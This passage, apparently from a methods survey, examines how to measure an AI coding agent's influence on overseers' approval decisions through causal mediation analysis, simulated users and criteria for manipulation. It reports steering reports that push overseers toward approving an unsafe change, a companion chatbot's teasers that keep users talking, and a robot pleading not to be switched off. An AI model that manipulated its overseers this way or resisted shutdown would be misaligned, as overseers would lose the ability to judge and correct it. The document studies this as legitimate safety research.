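In the original worked example, the mediator was the belief that the change is safe. If the mediator is instead the first instruction, that belief becomes a treatment-induced confounder, because the first report changes it and it affects both instructions. Trust in the agent and knowledge of the plugin would be confounders of the same kind. In a session of twenty exchanges, every report could change all three again.

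A company might want to know how much of the first report's effect on the second instruction passed through the first instruction. If most of it did, requiring the agent to run a test regardless of the first instruction could prevent much of the later influence. But experiments cannot always answer this question.

### A limit that more experiments cannot remove

A path-specific effect is the effect of a treatment along chosen causal paths, while every other path behaves as if the treatment had not changed. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that no experiments on the variables in the causal diagram can determine such an effect if the diagram contains a variable W, other than the treatment, that meets three conditions:

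1. A chosen path leads from the treatment to W.
2. A chosen path leads from W to the outcome.
3. Another path leads from W to the outcome, and it is not a chosen one.

W is called a recanting witness because it has to behave as if the treatment had one value along one path and a different value along another. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, experiments can determine the effect.

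Their own example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through the antibiotics, so no experiment can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

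In the two-turn chain, the belief is the recanting witness because it affects the second instruction both directly and through the first instruction. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains the theorem as requiring each arrow leaving the treatment to carry only one version of it. The arrow from the first report to the belief would have to carry the neutral version for the path through the first instruction and the steering version for the direct path. Splitting the report into a safety claim and a request would not help, because both paths pass through the same belief.

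Numbers show what is missing. Suppose beliefs and first instructions follow the worked example, so that 40% of overseers believe the change is safe after the neutral report and 70% after the steering report. Suppose also that the first report affects the second instruction only through the belief and the first instruction, that there are no hidden common causes, and that overseers approve the update at these rates:

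| Belief after the first report | Did not approve the first change | Approved the first change |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that the change is safe | 10% | 10% |
| Believes it is safe | 30% | 80% |

Overall, 28% of overseers approve the update if their first report was neutral and 52% if it was steering, a total effect of 24 points. To find how much of this effect ran through the first instruction, we need the approval rate for overseers who hold the belief they would have after the steering report but gave the first instruction they would have given after the neutral one. That rate depends on how the belief an overseer would hold after one report is related to the belief the same overseer would hold after the other.

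- If the steering report convinces 30 in every 100 overseers and changes no other beliefs, the rate is 35.5% and the indirect effect is 16.5 points.
- If it convinces 60 and makes 30 others doubtful, the rate is 29.5% and the indirect effect is 22.5 points.

Every possible experiment would give the same results in both populations, so researchers can get a single answer only by adding an assumption. If they assume that the steering report never lowers belief, for example, the answer is 16.5 points. Avin and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in linear models. In this example, it would disappear if approving the first change had the same effect on the second instruction whatever the overseer believed.

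*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) separates four paths from treatment to outcome: direct, through the mediator alone, through the confounder alone, and through the confounder and then the mediator. Under standard assumptions, including cross-world ones, researchers can still estimate the first two but cannot separate the last two, which both pass through the confounder. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out the conditions for estimating the path through the mediator alone. In the example, this path is the effect of the steering report's pressure on the first instruction while the belief stays as the neutral report would leave it, and it comes to 6 points. The other 18 points involve a change in belief, and no experiment can show how much of that effect passed through the first instruction.

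Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) met the same limit in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, while looking for a way to train AI systems that have no incentive to manipulate users' preferences. Their method rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through those preferences. They point out that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulated environment or approximate them, for instance by treating preferences as if they had never changed. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

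### What researchers can still estimate

Researchers can estimate the total effect of a sequence of outputs without making assumptions about the overseer's beliefs. With two reports, each either steering or neutral, they randomly assign each overseer to one of four sequences and compare the final instructions. The second report has to make sense after whatever the overseer said in response to the first, so researchers should randomly assign rules for wording the reports rather than fixed texts. Ten reports would give 1,024 possible sequences, so a long study can test only a few of them.

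Researchers can also let the exchange run normally and randomise a single turn, such as whether the fifth report is steering or neutral. Everything that happened earlier is then a background variable, so they can compare the effect among overseers who approved the previous change with the effect among those who did not. The result applies only to the histories that this agent and these overseers tend to produce.

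In sequential randomisation, researchers randomly assign the first report and then independently randomise the second. This identifies a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the first report when everyone reads the same kind of second report. If overseers who began with a steering report still approve more updates than other overseers after a neutral second report, the first report's influence has lasted beyond the first exchange. Randomising the first instruction is harder, because the agent would sometimes have to disregard what the overseer said.

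For the route through the first instruction, researchers can estimate interventional effects, which draw each overseer's first instruction at random from a group's distribution. The g-formula calculates them. If L is the belief and M the first instruction,

E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σₗ Σₘ E(Y | a, l, m) × P(L = l | a) × P(M = m | a′).

Here G(a′) is an instruction drawn from those that follow report a′. The formula weights each belief by how common it is after report a, not among people who gave instruction m. This removes confounding by belief but keeps the report's effect on belief.

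In the example, if everyone who read the steering report approved the first change, 59% would approve the update (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80%). If none of them did, 24% would (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%), a difference of 35 percentage points. The steering report raises first approvals from 26% to 62%, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.36 × 0.35, or 12.6 points. A researcher who ignored belief would estimate about 20 points, because overseers who approve the first change are mostly those who believe it is safe, and those overseers are more likely to approve the update anyway.

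The interventional effect of 12.6 points is smaller than both natural indirect effects calculated above. This is because drawing instructions at random gives some first approvals to overseers who doubt the change, and for them the first approval has no effect on the second. The interventional effect is still useful to a company that plans to make first approvals less common regardless of what each overseer believes.

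### Dialogue as a sequence of texts

The g-formula becomes harder to use when the treatments are free text. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2024) applies it to people who write with a language model. In the paper's diagram, the person's edits are the treatments, the model's suggestions are the confounders, and the quality of the finished text is the outcome.

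The formula requires two conditions, sequential exchangeability and overlap. Sequential exchangeability means that the earlier texts capture everything that affects both the person's next edit and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues think this often holds, but a writer's skill may affect both the edits and the quality of the final text without being fully captured in the earlier texts. Overlap means that any edit could follow any earlier text. Zhang and colleagues accept that raw text fails this condition, since an edit about a prince and a princess makes no sense in an article about animals.

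They address this by studying style instead of particular words. The incremental stylistic effect is the change in the outcome per unit of a very small shift in style, such as formality, made at every turn. A writer can make almost any text slightly more formal, so overlap is more plausible. Zhang and colleagues also built an algorithm, CausalCollab, to estimate the effect from past conversations. On three datasets, it predicted counterfactual outcomes better than the alternatives they tried.

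To study influence on overseers, researchers would reverse the roles and treat the agent's reports as the treatments. They could then ask what would happen if every report were slightly more confident. Exchangeability is easier to defend in this direction. If the log contains everything the agent received, the agent's next report depends only on the log and on chance, so an overseer's hidden traits can affect the report only through what the log shows. Overlap is harder to satisfy, because almost every context in a long session is unique and the agent may never write a cautious report in some of them. Researchers would have to rely on a statistical model of which contexts are alike, unless they created overlap by randomising the wording of the reports.

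### How people change with repeated exposure

The effect of a steering report may also depend on how many the overseer has already read. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, published in July 2026, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how people adapt over time.

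Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that describe this adaptation. Their definitions compare decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation, but they also work for steering and neutral reports. Suppose each overseer reads ten reports, and that 26% approve at the tenth if all ten are neutral, 62% if only the tenth is steering, 45% if all ten are steering, and 20% if only the tenth is neutral.

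| Effect | Comparison at the tenth report | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First steering report, against none ever | 62 − 26 = +36 points |
| Habituation | Steering every time, against steering for the first time | 45 − 62 = −17 points |
| Global | Steering every time, against none ever | 45 − 26 = +19 points |
| Skilling | Steering until the ninth report and then neutral, against none ever | 20 − 26 = −6 points |

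The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, overseers have learned to discount steering reports and have become warier of neutral ones. A study of one exchange would find only the 36 points. Wang and Baiocchi use the skilling effect mainly to detect loss of human skill, so their outcome is whether the decision turned out well. To test for skill loss here, researchers would score whether each instruction was right, not whether it was an approval.

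Their design for estimating all four is a stepped "double wedge". Researchers randomly assign some people to have assistance throughout and others never to have it. Other groups gain or lose assistance at different times. At each point, they compare the average outcomes of groups with the relevant histories of assistance.

The common alternative is to randomise every decision separately, as in an interleaved design. Each person then has a history of both assisted and unassisted decisions, so nobody experiences full deployment. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the tool more readily as their exposure grows. The long-run error in the estimated global effect is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of decisions with assistance, μ is the tool's accuracy, and β is how much full exposure raises agreement. If half of the decisions have assistance, the tool is right 80% of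 the time and β is 0.2, the trial understates the improvement in accuracy by 6 percentage points.

The stepped design avoids this error but gives noisier estimates. In simulations of the same model, the stepped design had the smaller overall error only with more than about 175 decision-makers when β was 0.2, and about 3,678 when β was 0.05. Few studies of professional overseers could recruit so many people, so a small study may do better to compare only "always" with "never".

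Wang and Baiocchi also assume full mediation through the human's decision. This is reasonable when a recommendation can affect a patient only through a doctor, but doubtful for coding agents, whose reports can also mislead a later agent. They also assume that the algorithm stays fixed and recommends a single decision. They leave language models and mutual adaptation between people and systems to future work.

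### Habits in chat logs

Large chat logs cover longer periods than most trials. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the first prompt in each session and separated the task from the wording around it, to track both what people asked for and how they asked.

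Users settled into habits within a few sessions. Wording from their early sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often, and users whose early wording was more varied kept using the chatbot longer. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again.

We would expect these patterns if early replies trained people to write in certain ways, but also if people simply differ. Someone who writes "could you please" to everyone will do so in every session, whatever the chatbot replies. Enthusiasts may experiment more and also stay longer. Users chose when to try GPT-4, and may have done so when they already felt like experimenting. The researchers identified users by anonymised internet addresses, which people can share or change, so some apparent habits may belong to a household or an office. Zhu and colleagues state that they cannot assess causal claims with their data.

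Following the same person over time does not remove the problem, because the log has no record of how that person would have written if the early replies had been different. An experiment could randomise the style of a chatbot's first few replies to new users and compare the users' prompts a month later.

### Why a recorded dialogue cannot stand in for a new one

Replay worked for image prompts because each prompt stood alone. Suppose an overseer read the neutral report, asked "What happens if the connection times out?", and then wrote "Wait until Monday". Researchers could send both messages to an agent that writes steering reports and learn how it answers. But an overseer who had read the steering report might have written "deploy" and asked nothing. The replay removes the influence the researchers want to measure because it keeps the recorded messages.

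A language model that plays the overseer can write a new instruction after each output. Researchers can also return it to the same starting point and show it the other report, to see how it replies to each. A recanting witness is then no obstacle, because they can record the simulated overseer's stated belief under both reports. However, the results from the simulator apply to people only if people would react to the change of report in the same way.

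### How closely simulated users match people

Some simulators now sound human. In the evaluation for *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one real and one simulated dialogue and picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When the simulator was a general-purpose language model, they picked correctly more than 98% of the time. Simulators did less well in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), where the best one, UserLM-2.0, passed the naturalness tests in 71.8% of conversations, while real conversations always passed.

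A simulated user can also sound human without behaving like one. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested retrieval, which gives a simulator stored text to draw on as it writes. Retrieval made the wording of 11 of 12 models more like that of real users, but on each measure of how users give feedback, only 3 of 10 models improved.

Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulation methods with 1,000 real dialogues and found that the simulated users gave far more positive feedback and caused less friction. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared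 with one another scored 92.7. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

An overly agreeable simulator might approve too many plugins after either report. If the excess were the same in both arms, it would cancel out when researchers subtracted one approval rate from the other. Measuring influence depends more on whether the simulator changes its behaviour by the right amount when the output changes.

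Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this using real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user said. Huang gave simulators each conversation up to that point and compared their next message with the real user's. The table shows how often real users and simulators pushed back. Huang ran the Claude simulators on only about 200 of the conversations, in which real users pushed back at almost the same rates as in the full set.

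| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

Opus pushed back far too often. Luna's overall rate was closer to that of real users, but Opus responded to the chatbot's stance much more as they did. Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a position, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if a judge model rated the position correct and 58% if not. The rates for real users were 7% and 12%. Luna often disputed the claim that its own character had made. Showing it examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to that of real users but did not make it more sensitive to stance.

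A simulator like Luna would be a poor substitute for the plugin's overseer. Both reports give the same facts, so a simulator that mostly checks facts could miss the effect of the steering language. Huang's comparison also has weaknesses, since nobody randomised the chatbot's stance and language models labelled the replies. Huang recommends randomising both stance and correctness for people and simulators.

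Simulated experiments have a mixed record more generally. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated results with published studies of people. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size.

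Simulators are therefore better suited to preparing an experiment than to replacing one. They can help researchers spot reports that make no sense after certain instructions and choose which turns to randomise. Before using a simulator for more than this, researchers should check whether it reproduces the 36-point effect they found in people. A simulator that does so at the first report may still adapt differently from people by the tenth, so researchers should also randomise some of the later reports shown to real overseers and compare the effects there.

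## Measurement, bundled outputs and small samples

Even for a single exchange, the mediation formula requires researchers to know what each overseer believed. They can randomise the report and count the approvals, but they usually have only the overseers' own answers about what they believed, and some of those answers will be wrong.

### Wrong answers to the belief question

Suppose that in the worked example, each overseer's recorded answer to "Is the change safe?" has only an 80% chance of matching what they believe, because some overseers click carelessly and others take "safe" to mean that a failure would do little harm. Suppose also that these errors do not depend on the report or the instruction.

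The errors shrink both factors in the indirect effect. The recorded share of believers is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% after the neutral report and 62% after the steering report, so the steering report seems to raise belief by 18 points instead of 30. The recorded believers also include some doubters, and the recorded doubters some believers, which narrows the gap between the two groups' approval rates from 40 points to 23 after the neutral report and from 60 points to 32 after the steering report. The estimated indirect effects are therefore 0.18 × 0.23 ≈ 0.04 and 0.18 × 0.32 ≈ 0.06, instead of 0.12 and 0.18.

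| Correct answers | Belief-first indirect effect (points) | Report-first indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The total effect stays at 36 points because it doesn't depend on the belief question, so the formula counts whatever the indirect effect loses as direct. With 80% accuracy, the report-first direct effect rises from 18 points to 30. A company might then conclude that beliefs hardly matter and work only on the report's tone, even though half of the effect ran through belief.

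Researchers who know the question's accuracy can correct for its errors. If 44% of overseers tick "safe" and the question is 80% accurate, the true share of believers is (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60 = 40%. The same calculation, applied separately to those who approved and those who did not, recovers the original approval rates. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy, and a researcher who assumed 85% would get indirect effects of about 9 and 13 points, still well below the correct 12 and 18.

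One way to estimate the accuracy is to ask a second question in different words. If each question is 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the two answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But if overseers misread both questions in the same way, the answers will agree more often and the questions will look more accurate than they are.

### When to ask

Asking an overseer a question before they give an instruction can change the instruction. An overseer who is asked whether the plugin is safe may look at the evidence again or feel bound to act consistently with their answer. Suppose the question changes the approval rates from 26% and 62% to 24% and 50%. The effect of the steering report then falls from 36 points to 26, and the mediation analysis applies only to people who have just been prompted to think about safety.

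Asking overseers about their beliefs after they give the instruction does not affect the instruction, but they may rationalise it in their answers. Suppose 40% of overseers believe the change is safe whichever report they read, belief has no effect on approval, and everyone who approves later claims to have thought the change was safe. The recorded share of believers would be 56% in the neutral arm and 77% in the steering arm, and no recorded doubter would have approved. The formula would then give indirect effects of 10 and 17 points, although both true effects are zero.

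Researchers can check for both problems by randomly assigning overseers to answer the question before the instruction, after it, or not at all. They can then compare approvals between those asked beforehand and those never asked to see whether the question changed the effect of the report. This comparison would need about 680 overseers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36 points to 26.

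Strong rationalisation is easier to detect. In the example above, 40% of overseers who read the steering report would say "safe" if asked beforehand and 77% if asked afterwards. About 25 people in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. But an overseer who has answered the question once will expect it again, so in a study with several tasks, researchers should ask it only in the last one.

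The timing of measurement matters for background attitudes too. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, employees first reported their attitudes to AI after a difficult task, which had left the treatment group with less favourable attitudes than the control group. The treatment group's attitudes then improved more than the control group's during a training exercise. The paper concludes that this larger improvement was probably recovery from the first task and not an effect of the training.

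### Reports that differ in several ways at once

The plugin's two reports give the same facts, but one could still be shorter, warmer or easier to read. Randomisation gives the correct effect of reading one report instead of the other, but it does not show that confidence caused the difference.

Suppose researchers have a language model write 100 confident and 100 cautious reports, and randomly assign one to each overseer. The confident reports average 100 words and the cautious ones 150. If each extra word lowers approval by 0.2 points, length accounts for 10 points of the 36-point difference in approval, so attributing the whole difference to confidence would overstate its effect by 10 points.

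Researchers can't reliably compare confident and cautious reports that are otherwise alike by matching them on a detailed embedding, a list of numbers that represents many features of a text's meaning and style. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an embedding also records whether the report is confident, so reports with the same embedding are either all confident or all cautious. This violates overlap and leaves no confident reports to compare with cautious ones. A cruder embedding would avoid the problem but might miss other differences that matter.

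Their remedy, residualisation, removes information about the treatment from the embedding before using it as a control. A model predicts each number in the embedding from whether the text is in the treated or the control group. The researchers subtract that prediction and adjust for what remains. A simpler version drops the dimension along which the texts vary most, which often holds much of the information about the treatment.

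To test this, Feldman and colleagues took 300 texts each from collections of council meeting comments, political advertisements and Reddit comments. They had language models respond to each text 25 times, increasing one internal feature of the model by a different amount each time, starting from zero. Across all the features they tried, this produced 607,500 texts. They then compared the texts in which the feature was strongest with those in which it was weakest, using simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Adjusting for the residualised embeddings gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full ones.

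This test was favourable to the method because no people read the texts and the researchers simulated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings. The method can do much worse if the groups differ in other ways on average. In the plugin example, residualising length means subtracting each group's average. A confident report of 80 words and a cautious one of 130 are both 20 words below their group's average, so the method treats them as equally long. The 50-word difference remains, along with the 10-point bias.

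Feldman and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other features still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome can respond to those features. Here δ is 50 words and L is 0.2 points per word, so the bound is 20 points. The bound is useful only if the texts were already similar in other respects.

It is therefore better to prevent the differences when writing the reports, by matching them for length and facts or by varying length and confidence independently. Researchers should also write many reports of each kind. With a single pair, every overseer who reads the confident wording also reads the shorter text, so recruiting more overseers cannot separate the effects of wording and length.

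*Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects* (Dhawan, Paruthi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require choosing a feature in advance. It estimates the effect of each whole text, then uses those estimates to calculate the effects of features such as length or sentiment. In a partly simulated test with 10,000 Amazon reviews, it performed at least as well as training a separate model for each feature. The method assumes no unmeasured confounding, which random assignment of reports would ensure. Even then, an average over long reports would include the effects of whatever else long reports tend to contain, so it would not isolate the effect of length.

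### Why indirect effects need more people

To detect an indirect effect, researchers usually have to detect both the link from the report to the belief and the link from the belief to the instruction. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting each link, it has only about a 64% chance of detecting both.

The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, assuming no confounding. The indirect effects are belief-first. In the last two rows, the steering report raises belief by 10 points instead of 30, so the indirect effect is 4 points.

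| Effect to detect | Accuracy of the belief question | Overseers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of 36 points | Not needed | 30 |
| Indirect effect of 12 points | 100% | 50 |
| Indirect effect of 12 points | 80% | 150 |
| Indirect effect of 4 points | 100% | 390 |
| Indirect effect of 4 points | 80% | 1,080 |

Measuring an effect precisely also takes a larger sample than detecting it. Researchers would need about 600 overseers in each arm to estimate the 12-point indirect effect to within 3 points either way, even if the belief question measured beliefs perfectly.

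Many studies are too small for mediation analysis. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* had an 80% chance of detecting differences of 0.4 standard deviations between its groups. For one of its attitude measures, it had only a 35% chance of detecting the difference it observed, and by its own calculation it would have needed 307 people per group. These figures are for simple differences between groups, and detecting an indirect effect of similar size would usually require more people.

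The uncertainty in an indirect effect is also lopsided, because the effect is a product. In the example, the two links are 30 and 40 points, which gives a product of 12 points. If chance raises both estimates by half, to 45 and 60, the product rises by 15 points to 27, but if chance lowers both by half, to 15 and 20, the product falls by only 9 points to 3.

A symmetric confidence interval does not account for the skew in the product's distribution. With 30 overseers per arm and an estimate of exactly 12 points, such an interval would run from about −1 to 25 points, which includes zero. An interval that follows the shape of the distribution would exclude zero, running from roughly 1 to 28 points.

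Researchers usually get the second kind of interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their participants, allowing repeats, and recalculate the product. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations and trust, used 10,000 resamples. If participants worked in groups, researchers should resample whole groups, because members of the same group influence one another. Bootstrapping accounts only for random error, so it cannot correct for confounding or wrong answers.

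### Three mediation studies of people working with AI

Three published experiments show these problems in practice. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* is the field experiment that attributed 32.6% of one effect to document length. *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) studied whether asking an AI system for ideas leads to more creative writing. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI teammates with different personalities affect group discussions.

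| Study | What the researchers randomised | What they only measured | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* | How pairs worked with AI, tied to the time of day | Document length | For the difference in quality, but not for the share through length |
| Atzori and colleagues | Access to AI and the payment scheme | Requests for ideas, and similarity to the AI's text | None for hidden confounding in the main text |
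| Yan and colleagues | The number and personality of AI teammates | Nine features of the AI's wording | Alternative models, which do not test for hidden confounding |

The field experiment involved 388 employees of the retailer Gap, working in 194 pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Control pairs could use Microsoft Copilot however they liked. Treatment pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The treatment pairs' documents averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the control pairs.

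All the control pairs worked in the morning and all the treatment pairs in the afternoon, so the treatment combined the protocol with the time of day. The paper argues that tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because it was about three times the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research. But a technical problem that afternoon could also have contributed.

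The role of length is also hard to interpret because a language model graded the documents, and its scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.65). Control pairs wrote 740 words on average and treatment pairs 454. The 32.6% may therefore partly reflect the grader's bias toward long documents.

A treatment-induced confounder is also likely. Of the 62 treatment pairs with usable data on how they worked, 23 had been unable to meet. The lost time could make a document both shorter and worse, and the analysis would attribute some of the drop in quality to length. Dropout is another problem, because only 71 of the 97 treatment pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 control pairs. The researchers decided on the mediation analysis after seeing that the grader favoured long documents, and warned that its assumption of no hidden confounding was strong.

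The same paper attributes 72.9% of the treatment's total effect on a second task to length, but that effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so it may not exist.

Atzori and colleagues asked 360 participants in Venice to write a short text about what they would create if they could do so just by thinking. They gave 212 participants, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. Four raters then scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10. Access raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, depending on which variables the model included.

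The mediation analysis includes only the participants with access, and tests whether those who requested ideas got higher scores because their texts resembled the AI's replies more closely. Participants chose whether to request ideas and how much of the AI's text to use. Someone with no ideas might request them and use a lot of the AI's text, and so might someone who wants to finish quickly. Hidden confounding could therefore affect every link, including the total effect of requesting ideas.

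In the fuller model, requesting ideas was associated with a score 0.44 points higher, of which 0.26 ran through similarity and 0.19 was direct. The paper calls the direct effect negligible, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.65, so it could be larger than the estimated total effect. The paper also describes the indirect effect as statistically significant, but in this model it falls just short of significance (0.257, with a standard error of 0.134). It is significant in the simpler model and when the researchers use a continuous measure of idea requests. The fuller model also adjusts for the length of the finished text, which requesting ideas could itself have changed.

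Yan and colleagues randomised the cause. Their 905 participants held ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. Some groups included one or two AI teammates instructed to be supportive or contrarian. Participants did not know that any teammate might be an AI. Contrarian teammates made people feel less safe about speaking up, and groups of two people and one contrarian AI had worse discussions than all-human groups.

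The proposed mediators were nine features of the AI's wording, such as positive emotion and conflict, scored by a program that counts words from fixed lists. The table shows the estimated effects, in standard deviations, of changing from entirely supportive to entirely contrarian AI teammates.

| Outcome | Through the nine features | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak up | −0.09 (−0.34 to 0.16) | −0.56 (−0.86 to −0.25) |
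| Quality of discussion | −0.25 (−0.51 to 0.02) | −0.89 (−1.20 to −0.61) |

Both intervals for the total indirect effect include zero, although the abstract reports partial mediation for discussion quality. The abstract's claim is based on individual features, especially positive emotion, which had an indirect effect of −0.42. The researchers tested these features separately and did not adjust for the number of features tested.

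The AI teammates communicated only through text, and both personalities followed the same rules for when to post, so almost any effect the personalities had on people must have come through the messages. Yan and colleagues conclude that the effect on safety was largely direct and non-linguistic, but the large "direct" effect more likely reflects influence that the nine word counts missed. For example, a contrarian teammate can dismiss someone's idea without using any word on the list for conflict.

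The AI's wording also depended on the group. If the human members were already quarrelling, the AI's replies might contain more conflict language, and the members would also feel less safe. The AI's conflict language would then appear to make them feel less safe even if it had no effect. The researchers repeated the analysis with alternative models, but this does not rule out that possibility.

### The closest studies of stopping an AI system

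No published experiment appears to estimate how much of an AI system's influence on an overseer's instruction ran through a mediator. Two studies of ordinary users come close, because both examine how a machine's response affects people who are about to stop using it.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomised Jessie's reply. People who received a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those told that Jessie wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.60.

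A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the same teaser after chats of 5 or 15 minutes. After the conversation ended, participants rated how curious they had felt after the reply and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The estimated indirect effect through curiosity was 0.30 messages after the short chat (95% interval 0.12 to 0.51) and 0.25 after the long one (0.10 to 0.44). If the teaser added about 3.4 messages, as in the first experiment, curiosity accounted for less than a tenth of its effect.

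That seems low, because coders who read a sample of the continued conversations from the first experiment found curiosity in every one that followed the teaser. The ratings may have measured curiosity badly, or people may have answered "Sure what is it?" out of habit, without feeling very curious. Answers to the three curiosity questions agreed closely, but this doesn't rule out bad measurement, because answers given together after the event can share the same error.

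The estimates also depended on which mediators were in the model. Curiosity and enjoyment were strongly correlated (0.74). The indirect effect through curiosity on the number of words people wrote after the long chat was 1.91 and statistically significant when curiosity was the only mediator, but 0.13 and not significant when enjoyment was also included.

The other study involved an actual shutdown. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, had 85 people plan a week and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged a randomly chosen half not to and said it was scared. Of these 43 people, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The total effect is 28 percentage points, with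 a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 42.

Horstmann and colleagues did not estimate what mediated this choice. In their mediation analyses, they tested whether another randomised feature, the robot's chatty or businesslike manner during the tasks, changed how long people hesitated by changing how much they liked the robot. The indirect effect was −0.53 seconds, with an interval from −3.32 to 0.40. Participants rated the robot's likeability after deciding whether to switch it off, so the decision could have affected the rating. The analysis of hesitation also excluded everyone who kept the robot on, and the robot may have influenced those people most.

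The study's only evidence about what led to the choice itself is the reasons participants wrote down afterwards. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, while others said they were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong. Any of these could be a real mediator, or an explanation that participants thought of after making the choice.

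## When influence counts as manipulation

A randomised experiment can show that a report changed people's instructions, but sometimes a report should change them. Suppose the agent runs the plugin in OpenCode itself, sees it hang, and writes a third report describing the hang. If only 4% of overseers then approve, approvals are 22 points lower than with the neutral report and 58 points lower than with the steering report. The largest effect in the example would come from a report that nobody would object to. A small effect can also be a fault. If the agent mentioned the hang so vaguely that 60% still approved, approvals would be only 2 points lower than with the steering report, and most overseers would have missed what they needed to know.

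To call an influence manipulation, researchers therefore need a standard from outside the experiment.

### Common criteria

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that no definition is generally accepted. Other work puts more weight on reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. In rational persuasion, by contrast, people change their minds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as often covert, or as using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass deliberation.

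These criteria give different verdicts on the steering report.

| Criterion | Influence is manipulation if | The steering report |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | It deceives the person | Unclear, because the stated facts are true but "should start normally" goes beyond them |
| Scrutiny | It works only while the person does not examine the evidence | Yes, for overseers who would change their answer after checking |
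| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to change their mind | Probably yes for the confident tone, no for an open request to reply "deploy" |
| Incentive | The system gains by changing what people do | Yes, if training rewarded approvals |
| Intent | The system plans how the influence will serve an objective | No, if the tone is only a habit from training |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off | Only if the plugin fails |

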